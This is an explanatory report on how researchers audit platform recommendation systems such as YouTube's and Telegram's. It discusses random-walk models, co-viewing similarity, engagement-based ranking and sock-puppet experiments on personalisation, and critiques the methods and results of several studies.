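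Between May and July 2019, the researchers collected 2,474,044 video recommendations from video pages and 14,283 channel recommendations from the "Related Channels" list on each channel's page. They connected through seven locations in the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil and did not log in. They visited the channels in random order so that recommendations based on the current session would not bias the results. This precaution suggests that the browser may have kept some cookies between pages.

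In both graphs the nodes are channels, so a suggested video counts as a link from one channel to another. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the collection 19 times for videos and 22 times for channels, and weighted each link by how often it appeared. This weighting is an alternative to the plateau, and it keeps rare suggestions in the graph but gives them little weight. They assigned all suggestions that led outside the 349 channels to a single node called "Other".

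The table gives the percentage of links from each group to the others, with channel recommendations before the slash and video recommendations after it.

| From | To I.D.W. | To Alt-lite | To Alt-right | To media | To "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.D.W. | 52.8 / 19.0 | 22.9 / 1.6 | 0 / 0.03 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 21.2 / 76.4 |
| Alt-lite | 13.7 / 2.5 | 55.2 / 12.7 | 3.4 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 25.0 / 81.5 |
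| Media | 4.9 / 0.3 | 4.4 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 28.8 / 14.8 | 61.9 / 84.8 |

(The published figures for channel recommendations from the Alt-right add up to about 117%, so at least one of them must be wrong, and the table omits that group.)

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated 10,000 five-step walks for each starting group. They picked the first channel with a probability proportional to its subscriber count and followed links according to their weights. They define reachability as the share of walks that have found at least one channel of a given group by a given step.

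With channel recommendations, about 25% of walks from the I.D.W. reached an Alt-lite channel within five steps. About 4% of walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel, as did 1.5% of walks from the I.D.W. With video recommendations, only about 0.05% of walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel. The same observer visiting the same pages could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how close the Alt-right was, depending on which type of recommendation they followed.

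The rule for choosing where a simulated walk starts also affects the result. In the table, 22.9% of channel recommendations from the I.D.W. lead to the Alt-lite, but a simulated walker had only about a 10% chance of being on an Alt-lite channel after one step. This is probably because the walks usually began at the largest I.D.W. channels, which linked to the Alt-lite less often than the small ones did.

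The walks on the two graphs also followed different rules. In the channel graph, a walk ended when it reached "Other". In the video graph, so many links led there that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues barred the walker from taking them. Under that rule, about 7% of video walks from the I.D.W. reached the Alt-lite within five steps, but this figure applies only to a walker who never leaves the 349 channels. From the I.D.W., 76.4% of video recommendations led outside those channels. If that share held at every step, the chance of staying inside for five steps would be about $0.236^5$, or less than one in a thousand. Real paths could also leave the tracked channels and return, which the graph does not record. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider the video walks less realistic and give more weight to the channel walks.

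The most striking walk results come from YouTube's "Related Channels" list, which few people seem to have used and which no longer exists. On 13 May 2019, YouTube's *Heads up* (2019) announced that the list would disappear three days later because of very low usage, and added that it had only ever appeared on desktop computers. That date is hard to reconcile with a collection period of May to July, unless YouTube removed the list gradually or the channel rounds finished early.

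### Assumptions about the walker

A link in these graphs means that YouTube suggested a video to an observer with no viewing history, and a path means that someone could get from one video to another by following such suggestions. To calculate how likely a path is, auditors have to assume how a user behaves. Their modelled user usually picks suggestions at random, never searches for anything and does not lose interest. In *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, the paths of real participants looked very different from those of simulated browsers.

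Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, make the walker's persistence explicit. After each video the walker stops with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows a link. If video $i$ has a harm score $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, the total harm $E_i$ that a walker starting at $i$ can expect to meet is

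$$E_i = c_i + \sum_j p_{ij} E_j$$

where the $p_{ij}$ for each video add up to $1 - \alpha$. They call this total "exposure", but it is the exposure of a simulated walker, not of real people. On graphs made from YouTube data that Horta Ribeiro and others had collected, with several hundred thousand links, they found that replacing just 100 links could halve it.

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. In the four-video example, suppose D is harmful ($c = 1$) and the others are not. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a walker watches five videos on average, and $E_A$, the expected number of visits to D, is about 0.67. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the walker watches 20 videos on average, and $E_A$ is about 3.19. The expected harm is nearly five times as high with the same links. The graph contains no information about which value of $\alpha$ is closer to how people behave.

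## Content relevance, engagement and personalisation

Suppose a recommendation graph has an arrow from a video about canning vegetables to one about repairing shortwave radios. The auditor used a new browser, so the link cannot reflect the auditor's own viewing. The platform may have matched a word, since pressure canners and old radios both have valves. Or many people may watch both videos because both hobbies appeal to people who prepare for disasters, even though neither video mentions disasters.

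Calling a list "non-personalised" settles only one of three questions about how the platform made it:

| Question | One possible answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What makes two items related? | Topic: another canning video appears because the titles match | Co-viewing: the radio video appears because the same people watch both |
| What does the ranking aim at? | Similarity: the closest match comes first | Reactions: the video most likely to win a click, a long watch or a "like" comes first |
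| Whose behaviour counts? | Everyone's: all visitors get the radio video | This user's: only people who have watched radio videos before get it |

Any combination of answers is possible. A news site could choose articles by their text alone and still personalise them, by matching the words in articles a reader has opened. A video platform could show every visitor the same list of whatever videos keep people watching longest. When auditors remove the user's history, they fix the answer to the last question but not to the other two.

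Engagement can therefore shape recommendations even without a user history. Records of what people watched can determine which items count as related, and predictions of how people will react can determine their order.

### Items that the same people buy or watch

The best-known method of relating items through people's behaviour comes from Amazon. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, contrast it with content-based methods. When someone buys a *Godfather* DVD, a content-based method might recommend other crime dramas, or other films starring Marlon Brando or directed by Francis Ford Coppola. They thought such recommendations were often too general or too narrow.

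Their alternative, item-to-item collaborative filtering, ignores what the items are about. For each item, the program goes through every customer who bought it and records everything else that customer bought. It then calculates a similarity score for each pair of items and stores the scores in a table. To recommend items to a customer, it looks up the items the customer has bought or rated and combines their entries.

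Only the last step uses an individual's history. The table is based on the shopping habits of all customers (Amazon had more than 29 million at the time). If a shop showed an item's row on that item's page, every visitor would see the same list, and it would still be based entirely on other people's shopping habits. Amazon's patent application, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), describes collaborative filtering as working "without any analysis of item content".

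Linden and colleagues mention the cosine as a common similarity measure. If $c_i$ people bought or watched item $i$, and $c_{ij}$ of them also bought or watched item $j$, the cosine is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_i \, c_j}}$$

The table below applies it to the canning video, using invented numbers that include 1,000 viewers for that video. The last column instead divides $c_{ij}$ by the full product $c_i c_j$ and multiplies the result by 10,000 to make it readable.

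| Other video | Its viewers | Watched both | Cosine | Count over product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave radio repair | 400 | 200 | 0.316 | 5 |
| Another canning video | 900 | 90 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Hit song | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Obscure lecture | 5 | 4 | 0.057 | 8 |

Cosine similarity ranks the radio video closest to the canning video, with more than three times the score of the other canning video. A comparison of the texts would put the other canning video first. Raw counts rank the hit song first, which everybody watches, and the product formula ranks the lecture first, based on four people's viewing. An outsider who sees only the finished list doesn't know which formula the platform uses, and none of these calculations uses the history of the person looking at the list.

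YouTube's engineers (Davidson and colleagues, 2010) adopted the same idea under the name "co-visitation". Linden (2011), in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation*, called their system a variant of the Amazon method and quoted their finding that people clicked on co-visitation recommendations at 207% of the rate for a "Most Viewed" list. Click rates do not measure whether the recommended videos were on the same subject.

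A later Google paper, *Up Next* (Bendersky, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues, 2014), says more explicitly that co-view retrieval finds the videos people most often watched with the current one "regardless of their topicality". It also notes that suggestions can depend on the current video alone or take the user into account. Because co-view retrieval relies on viewing data, it may produce poor suggestions or none for new or rarely watched videos.

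Bendersky and colleagues therefore added a second source of candidates, which matched videos by topic, and tested the combination on live YouTube traffic for a month in 2013. The better of their two versions increased watch time by 1.3% overall. The gain was larger for news videos (3.5%) than for music (0.3%), and larger for videos less than a month old (3.3%) than for those more than a year old (1.1%). In a simulation, only about 14% of the top ten suggestions were videos that topic matching had found and co-viewing had missed.

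The system was experimental, and the percentages measure viewing time rather than the makeup of the lists. Still, they suggest that the signals differ from seed to seed. The list beside an old song probably relied much more on co-viewing than the list beside yesterday's news report, so an auditor who pooled the two would mix different kinds of link.

Even the topic matching relied partly on user behaviour. In one version, a video's topic got more weight if many of the videos people watched alongside it shared that topic. In the other, the program learned the weights by comparing suggestions users had clicked with those they had ignored. Matching by "content" on a large platform can therefore mean matching by the parts of it that have predicted people's behaviour.

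### What the ranking aims at

Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its main target from clicks to the time people spend watching. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the company compared clicking on videos to flipping through 20 television shows and said it wanted to favour videos people would actually watch. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for the change, which could both be true: a target based on clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and longer viewing brings in more advertising money. They add that researchers still haven't settled whether watch time is a good measure of satisfaction.

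By 2019 the ranking had several targets. The model that Kumthekar and colleagues describe predicts both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system then multiplies the predictions together, with weights that engineers tune by hand.

Changing those weights can reorder the same videos for the same visitor. Suppose video X has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a like, and video Y has a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a like. With equal weights, X scores $0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.002$ and Y scores $0.10 \times 0.03 = 0.003$, so Y comes first. If the engineers double the weight on clicks by squaring that term, X scores 0.0004 and Y scores 0.0003, so X comes first.

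This ranking also applies to visitors without a history. The model learned to make predictions from other users' logs, and it also uses the current video and the circumstances of the visit. When there is no history, it presumably predicts how people in similar circumstances would react. A logged-out list can therefore still be optimised for engagement, but for a typical visitor instead of a known one.

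Kumthekar and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. People often click a video because the system ranked it high, and a model trained on those clicks will rank the same video high again. They added a component to the model that estimates the effect of a video's position so that the system can discount that effect, but they call the wider problem an open question.

Co-viewing has a similar loop. If YouTube lists the radio video beside the canning video and another 100 canning viewers watch it, the radio video has 500 viewers, 300 of whom have also watched the canning video. The cosine rises from 0.316 to $300/\sqrt{1000 \times 500} = 0.424$. Someone who measured the overlap then would find 300 shared viewers, a third of whom came from the recommendation.

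### Can general recommendations promote extreme content?

In *Birds of a Feather Get Recommended Together*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2020) studied the lists of related channels that YouTube displayed until 2019, which they say were not personalised. They argued in Brookings that concern about personal filter bubbles had distracted people from a problem with general recommendations, which can promote extreme content even if everyone gets the same ones.

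They started from political channels and the most popular mainstream channels in each country and followed the channel recommendations for three steps. This gave them 13,529 channels for the United States and 8,000 for Germany. The American network had a large community that they labelled "Far-right & politics", in which the most recommended channel belonged to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. More than 160 channels in the network recommended it. Fox News came third. The German network's only political community included the established parties, but its most recommended channels were a far-right channel that featured Holocaust denial, the Russian state broadcaster RT Deutsch and a channel from the far-right party AfD.

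Kaiser and Rauchfleisch attribute this partly to a "Matthew effect", in which channels that are already successful receive more recommendations. They also say that the system groups channels by theme but cannot distinguish conservatives from Holocaust deniers. They do not blame YouTube alone, because more extreme people make political videos for the site than appear in mainstream media. They acknowledge that they cannot measure how the recommendations affected viewers.

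One reply is that such links only reflect relevance or a shared audience. If people who watch conservative commentary also watch Alex Jones, that overlap would explain why the system links the two. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) instead disputed the direction of the recommendations. They sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups, examined the flow of recommendations between them and concluded that YouTube's algorithm steered viewers away from radical content. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had studied the discontinued channel lists, so the two studies may have described different systems.

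The shared-audience reply explains how a general recommendation could promote an extreme channel, but it doesn't show that this isn't happening. Suppose 5% of a commentator's viewers also watch a Holocaust denier, and this overlap is enough to put the denier's channel on the list. The recommendation accurately reflects what those viewers do, but the platform also shows it to the other 95%, who have given no sign of wanting it.

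The networks don't show that YouTube favoured extreme channels over moderate ones with equally large shared audiences. Comparing them with random networks doesn't show this either, because almost any sensible recommender would produce networks that differ from random ones. A program that only matched words would produce thematic communities, and so would one that only counted shared viewers, since people who like a subject tend to watch several channels about it. The evidence supports the claim that general recommendations can lead to extreme channels, but it is much weaker on whether YouTube recommended those channels because of engagement rather than topic.

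### A case where the signal is known

Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, is an unusually clear example outside YouTube. Since November 2023, most channels have had a tab listing similar ones. Telegram's developer documentation, *Similar channels*, says it selects them using "similarities in their subscriber bases", so auditors don't have to guess whether topic or audience produced a link.

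The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Telegram's Toxic Recommendations Perpetuate Extremism* (2024) mapped these lists. The center, an American civil rights organisation, used a new account that had joined no channels. It started from 300 English-language extremist channels and followed the recommendations for three rounds, collecting 28,049 channels and 221,250 recommendations. The lists are slightly personalised because Telegram leaves out channels that a user has already joined, but this filter doesn't affect an account that has joined none.

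Telegram recommended 93 channels beside the official channel of the American commentator Tucker Carlson's network, and 67 of them (72%) were in Russian. A program that compared texts is unlikely to have chosen these for an English-language channel. They were probably recommended because many of the channel's subscribers read Russian. Carlson had recently interviewed Vladimir Putin and Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, which may have attracted those subscribers. The center describes a pipeline to Russian propaganda, but its 72% figure counts all Russian-language channels, some of which may not be propaganda.

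The report also found a far-right channel recommended alongside the channel of the Catholic archdiocese of Singapore. Examples like this show that audience overlap can connect very different subjects, but not how often this happens, because the center chose only extremist channels as seeds and gives no rate for ordinary ones.

Telegram replied that users are "only presented with content they have chosen to engage with", according to The Star's *Telegram pushes extremist groups to users* (2024). This describes the posts in a user's own channels better than the similar-channels tab. The center's account had joined nothing and still received the lists, although a person has to open the tab and then decide to join.

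*Fragmented Flows* (2025) tested how closely audience overlap follows content on fringe Italian channels. The study grouped 531 channels in several ways: by Telegram's similar-channel links, by the messages they forwarded, by the websites they cited and by the exact links they shared. It then compared the groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no more agreement than chance. The similar-channel groups scored 0.14 against shared websites, 0.20 against forwarding and 0.53 against shared links. So channels with similar audiences often shared some of the same material, but nobody could have worked out the recommendations reliably from the content that the channels circulated. (Two channels can discuss the same topic without sharing a link, so a comparison of their texts might have given a different score.)

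### Telling the signals apart from outside

On most platforms the auditor doesn't know the formula and has to look for traces of it. One approach is to build a text-similarity baseline. The auditor compares the titles, descriptions and transcripts of many videos with those of the seed, picks the 20 closest and checks how many are in the platform's list. If a recommended video ranks very low on textual similarity, like the radio video, this suggests that something other than textual similarity influenced the recommendation.

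If the two lists agree, the auditor learns less, because people tend to watch several videos on the same subject, so co-viewing would often pick the same ones. A mismatch is not conclusive either. For example, YouTube's topic labels in the 2013 experiment drew on search queries and playlist names, and an auditor working from transcripts would miss a connection that appeared only in those sources.

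A popularity baseline tests whether the list contains much more than current hits. The auditor can compare the recommendations with a random sample of popular videos in the same language and category, or check whether the same videos appear beside many unrelated seeds. If they do, general popularity is a plausible cause, but it is hard to separate from co-viewing. A hit shares many viewers with videos of all kinds, so a platform that uses raw co-view counts would recommend a hit song beside a canning video. View counts also partly result from earlier recommendations, so a video may be recommended for popularity that it gained by being recommended before.

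Newly uploaded videos provide a cleaner comparison. A video that nobody has watched has no co-viewers, so its first recommendations must be based on something else, such as its text, its channel or general popularity. The auditor has to collect these recommendations quickly, before viewing data builds up. Meßmer and Degeling explain that TikTok, for instance, shows a new video to a small number of users to gather data about it.

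This test can't rule out the influence of other videos' audiences. The platform has data on who watches the channel's older videos and could use it when recommending the new one. The content codes in YouTube's newer retrieval system make the problem worse, because they partly reflect which videos people watch together. Even if a new video's code is computed from its content alone, the code could place it among videos grouped partly by other people's viewing.

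Auditors can then follow the new video as its audience grows. If its recommendation list starts close to the text baseline and moves away as views accumulate, co-viewing is a plausible cause. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019) combined a network of recommendation links between videos with the videos' daily view counts. But lists also change for other reasons. In Roth and colleagues' graphs, more than half of the stable suggestions were new after two weeks, even though most of the seed videos were already established. An auditor would need comparison videos of the same age and topic whose audiences stayed small, and even then the successful videos might differ in quality or in where people shared them.

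For a stronger test, an auditor could upload two nearly identical videos from new channels and recruit different groups of real people to watch each, such as gardeners and radio enthusiasts. If the videos' recommendation lists then diverged in the expected directions, the viewers would be almost the only possible cause. However, the platform might detect the duplicate or require more viewers than the auditor could recruit.

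Manual decisions can disturb all these tests. Late in the Southern Poverty Law Center's study, a neo-Nazi channel that had appeared in 564 recommendation lists suddenly disappeared from them. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch saw recommendations of the YouTuber Logan Paul fall after a scandal and thought YouTube had probably downranked the channel by hand. A link may therefore be missing because somebody removed it, even if the topics match and the audiences overlap.

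None of these comparisons shows what the ranking is optimised for. Clicks, viewing time and likes usually rise together, and outsiders can't see how long people watched a video or how many dismissed it. They also can't tell from a list of recommendations whether the people who received it were glad to get it.

### Asking the users

To find out whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they want, researchers need to ask them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each person, while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about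 both sets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading these political tweets, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the participants' own views.

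A blank account could not have produced this result, because it follows nobody and so has no chronological feed to compare, and there are no user preferences to report. But the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the ranking target. Twitter's algorithm could also choose tweets from accounts that the participant didn't follow, so some of the difference may come from the larger pool of tweets. Both feeds were also specific to each participant, so the effect sizes don't carry over to a list that every visitor sees.

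A newer study of X in *PNAS* also found that the platform's ranking favoured posts that provoke anger, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, researchers compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological feed and a redesigned one called "diversified extremity". Both alternatives showed users less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience, according to Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026).

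## How much a user's history changes the recommendations

Roth and colleagues found that repeated requests for the same video return different lists of suggestions even without any history. So if an auditor sees that half of the suggestions differ between a browser with a history and one without, the history may explain all, some or none of the difference.

### Separating history from noise

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, listed several reasons why identical Google searches can return different results. Google constantly updates its index, its data centres can hold slightly different versions of that index, it adapts results to the searcher's location, and it runs live experiments. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing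 chain, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii. This carry-over effect disappeared after about ten minutes.

They removed as much of this noise as they could. Their accounts sent the same search at the same time to the same Google address, from neighbouring IP addresses, and waited 11 minutes before the next search. To measure the remaining noise, they gave one account in each experiment a duplicate with the same profile and actions, so any difference between the two accounts' results had to be noise.

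The effect of personalisation is then the average difference between lists from different conditions, minus the average difference between lists from the same condition:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{d}_{\text{across}} - \bar{d}_{\text{within}}$$

In an invented example, four browsers open the same video at the same time from the same town. Two have no history, and two have watched the same 40 cookery videos. Each gets 20 suggestions. Within each pair, 6 of the 20 suggestions differ (30%). Between a browser with the cookery history and one without, 11 differ on average (55%). The estimated effect of the history is 55 − 30 = 25 percentage points, or five suggestions out of 20. An auditor with only one browser of each kind would have reported 55%, more than twice that estimate.

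The subtraction can also underestimate the effect, especially on noisier platforms, because noise and history sometimes change the same place in the list. If noise changes 30% of the places and history independently changes a share $p$, the total difference is $1 - 0.7(1 - p)$. A total difference of 55% then means $p$ is about 36%, while subtraction gives 25%.

Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people with active Google accounts through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On average, 11.7% of their search results differed because of personalisation. But when the researchers built accounts that differed in one respect at a time, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. Search history, clicks and browsing history made no more difference than noise. These results come from autumn 2012 and concern search rather than recommendations. The researchers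 also waited 11 minutes between searches, which excluded the effect of very recent searches, the one part of a user's history that had clearly mattered in an earlier test.

### The current video and the videos before it

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, used the same kind of subtraction for the list beside a video. They gave each sock puppet a history of 32 videos. One training set consisted of fringe videos, averaging 25,000 views, from Reddit forums for flat-earthers, climate sceptics and similar groups. The other consisted of popular videos on the same topics, averaging 5.9 million views, which YouTube's search returned for queries such as "flat earth debunked". Each trained puppet then opened one of two seed videos, a fringe one with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with more than 3.8 million. Neither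 seed shared a topic with the training sets.

The puppets collected a tree of recommendations from each seed. One puppet can't explore a whole tree, because the videos it watches on one branch may affect its recommendations on the next. Chandio and colleagues therefore sent five identically trained puppets down five different paths, each ten videos deep, and combined the records. They synchronised the trees so puppets from different groups reached the same position within a few seconds of each other. At every position they recorded at least 40 suggestions and calculated the average number of views, the variety of channels (measured as entropy) and the similarity of the titles and descriptions.

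The table shows how much each change affected the average views of the recommended videos, after subtracting the differences between identically configured trees.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect (million views) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set | Niche seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed | Mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
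| Seed | Niche training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |

Chandio and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have a strong "recency bias", meaning that one recent video can outweigh many earlier ones. On average, the seed had a larger effect than the training set. But with the niche seed, changing the training set had a larger effect (1.82 million) than changing the seed did after mainstream training (1.51 million), though the intervals overlap. The variety of channels barely depended on the seed or the training set, except that after niche training, the niche seed led to less variety than the mainstream one.

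The design also favoured finding a larger effect for the seed than for the history. The two seeds covered different topics, while the two training sets deliberately covered the same ones, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a history of cookery videos would change the list compared with a history of football. The puppet also followed recommendations from one video to the next, so changing the seed usually changed every later video it watched. The "seed effect" therefore combines the effect of the current video with that of the most recent part of the history.

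The results were also noisy. Two groups of four trees had the same mainstream training and seed, but the recommended videos averaged 7.15 million views in one group and 10.71 million in the other, a larger gap than any effect in the table. Chandio and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the comparisons between a handful of trees, so the true uncertainty may be larger than those intervals.

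### Logged in, logged out and without a history

Chandio and colleagues also compared puppets logged in to new accounts with puppets that had no account but kept YouTube's cookies. They found no significant difference in views, channel variety or topic, and advise auditors that a browser with cookies is as good as an account.

Both groups had watched the same 32 mainstream videos before the test, so the experiment compared a history stored in an account with one stored in a cookie. It did not include a browser with no watch history, so the result is not evidence that a logged-out observer sees what real users see.

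The test was also small, with four trees in each group. The interval for average views runs from −0.90 to 0.99 million, which includes the effect of 0.84 million that Chandio and colleagues found when they changed the entire training set under the mainstream seed. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference.

Deleting the watch history did change the recommendations. Chandio and colleagues trained another group of logged-in puppets, cleared their history before collecting recommendations and compared them with puppets that kept theirs. The recommended videos averaged 12.34 million views when the history was cleared and 8.47 million when it was kept. After the correction for noise, the effect was 2.65 million views (1.82 to 3.46 million), and the topics also differed significantly. Channel variety may have risen slightly, but the interval for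 that effect includes zero.

This comparison is much more relevant to an audit of logged-out recommendations. Although the puppets had watched very popular videos, YouTube recommended less popular videos to those that kept their history than to those whose history was cleared. Recommendations made without a history may therefore favour popular videos more than real viewers' recommendations do, although this experiment used only one seed and one training set. The difference at the seed could be larger or smaller than the average, because the cleared puppets started building a new history as soon as they moved down the tree. Chandio and colleagues also caution that a cleared account may not be equivalent to a new one.

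A brief remark in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the finding on cookies. The researchers ran pilot tests before choosing how to set up their sock puppets, and they report that the similarity between recommended items and videos already watched differed between logged-out browsing and logged-in accounts. They give no figures and don't say where on YouTube the recommendations appeared or which kind of browsing produced the closer match. They also had a practical reason to prefer accounts, because a browser that crashes or restarts during a session of several days can lose its cookies and its history with them.

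The two findings may both be right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with the puppet's own history, while Chandio and colleagues compared different puppets' recommendations with each other. A small difference could also be detectable in one study but too small to distinguish from noise in the other. Without figures from the pilot, though, nobody can judge how much weight to give it.

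### What real users saw when they logged out

Data donated to the DataSkop project in 2021 allow a comparison with real user histories. The project's software recorded what YouTube showed each participant while logged in and then again after logging out. *The Tree of Complexity*, an analysis by the Berlin think tank interface, uses data from 2,600 to 4,400 participants, depending on the test.

The effect of a user's history depended heavily on where the recommendations appeared. A playlist of top news stories was almost the same for everyone. Among people who donated data in the same hour, over 75% saw more than 90% of the same videos. Search results were also fairly similar between users, and similar whether or not they were logged in. For logged-in users, however, on average half of the first ten suggestions beside a playing video came from channels they subscribed to or had watched before.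 After they logged out, the suggestions seemed unrelated to their subscriptions or viewing, and the share from established news sources rose from 32% to 68%.

These percentages describe a few German political and news videos and the autoplay chains that followed them, and the volunteers don't represent all YouTube users. Even so, logging out seems to have had a much larger effect here than in the experiment by Chandio and colleagues, probably because "logged out" meant different things in the two studies. The puppets in that experiment had built up their history in the same browser used for the test. The DataSkop participants had built up most of theirs in an account, and logging out apparently separated them from it, although interface notes that cookies stayed active during at least part of the logged-out test.

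One of the DataSkop seeds was a video, no longer on YouTube, about alleged long-term effects of mRNA vaccines. For this seed, interface listed 25 suggested videos related, some only loosely, to vaccine scepticism, alternative medicine or esotericism, and counted how many appeared in each user's first ten suggestions. Of 3,506 users, 273 (about 8%) got three or more. To check whether chance could explain this cluster, interface drew 10,000 random sets of 25 other videos that YouTube had recommended at least as often. For every set, at most 250 users saw three or more of its videos.

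The users in the cluster tended to have no watch history, because they had never watched anything, had switched the history off or had deleted it. People with an empty history got an average of three videos from the list, while people with a history got none, though that zero is presumably a rounded or typical value. This difference suggests that the current video may influence recommendations more when YouTube has no history to use.

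At this seed, having no history was associated with more problematic suggestions. This resembles the invented example in which 5% of the default list was extreme and most viewers' histories removed those items. Users were not randomly assigned, and people who delete their history may differ from others in ways the data didn't measure, but interface found the two groups similar in age, gender, postal area and subscriptions.

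### Two crawls from the same video

History can also change the shape of a recommendation graph. Le Merrer and Trédan (2017), in *The topological face of recommendation*, ran two YouTube crawls from a popular Lady Gaga video, starting them a few seconds apart. One crawl appeared to YouTube as a new visitor, while the other sent a cookie that identified it as a returning visitor with a history. Both followed 19 suggestions per video for four steps.

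| | New visitor | Returning visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 14,121 | 8,786 |
| Links | 36,435 | 24,731 |
| Large clusters | 7 | 3 |
| Videos with links from more than 100 others | 3 | 10 |

The returning visitor's graph had about 38% fewer videos than the new visitor's, and more of its links led to the same few. Le Merrer and Trédan think YouTube kept recommending what it expected the returning visitor to enjoy, while it offered the new visitor sport, news and other categories, probably to learn that visitor's tastes. In three crawls as the returning visitor, YouTube marked about 20% of the suggestions "Recommended for you". When they removed these links, the paths between videos became longer, so the personal suggestions had been shortcuts between distant parts of the graph.

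This comparison rests on one pair of crawls from one seed, with no duplicate of either visitor. A second new visitor might have produced a graph of 10,000 or 14,000 videos. Noise adds up over four steps, as the calculations for Roth and colleagues' graphs showed, so the 38% could be far from the true figure. The extra hubs and the "Recommended for you" labels make it plausible that history has an effect, but they don't show how large it is.

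If the pattern is general, an auditor who crawls YouTube without a user history and uses graph size to measure how narrow its recommendations are would overestimate the variety that returning visitors get.

### The homepage

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets to measure how different histories change the homepage. Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. The puppets were not signed in, so their histories depended on cookies. To classify a video, the researchers checked which well-known partisan figures the people who shared it followed on Twitter.

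The top homepage recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets, 24.1% of the centre puppets and 6.6% of the very-left puppets. With the same software and surface, history alone moved this share by almost 60 percentage points. The effect weakened further down the page. Of the first eight recommendations shown to very-right puppets, 48.0% were very right.

All of these puppets had a history, so the figures compare histories with one another and don't show what would be recommended to a browser without one. The centre puppets can't serve as a neutral substitute, because their top recommendation was centrist in 30.1% of cases and right or very right in 44.4%.

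Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* quotes Horta Ribeiro's objection that the puppets did not have real users' histories, so it is unclear how far the results apply to real people. Few people watch a hundred videos of one political leaning and nothing else. A history that also contained football and recipes would probably lead to fewer political videos on the homepage. The artificial histories are less of a problem for the narrower question of whether history can change the homepage.

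Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, examined how quickly YouTube's homepage changes. In May 2021 they divided 20 new, logged-in accounts into four groups of five. Each account watched 15 videos, and a program recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations after each one. A baseline group watched random videos that were not about conspiracy theories, and a second group watched random conspiracy videos. The other two groups started with five conspiracy videos, then repeatedly chose the suggested video most likely to be about a conspiracy theory. One of these groups chose from the list beside the current video, and the other chose from the homepage.

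Accounts that watched random conspiracy videos received 3.8 times as many conspiracy recommendations as the baseline over the whole experiment. The ratio was 4.8 for accounts that chose from the list beside the video and 6.3 for those that chose from the homepage. In most cases, four to six videos were enough to produce a stable, statistically significant difference from the baseline. The differences among the three conspiracy groups are less certain because each group had only five accounts, and only the difference between the random and homepage strategies was significant. A machine-learning classifier identified the conspiracy videos, so its errors affect the exact shares, but the same classifier was used for all groups.

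The homepage was slower to change back. Schellingerhout and colleagues had the same accounts watch 15 videos unrelated to conspiracy theories, and the share of conspiracy recommendations was still significantly above the baseline in most measurements.

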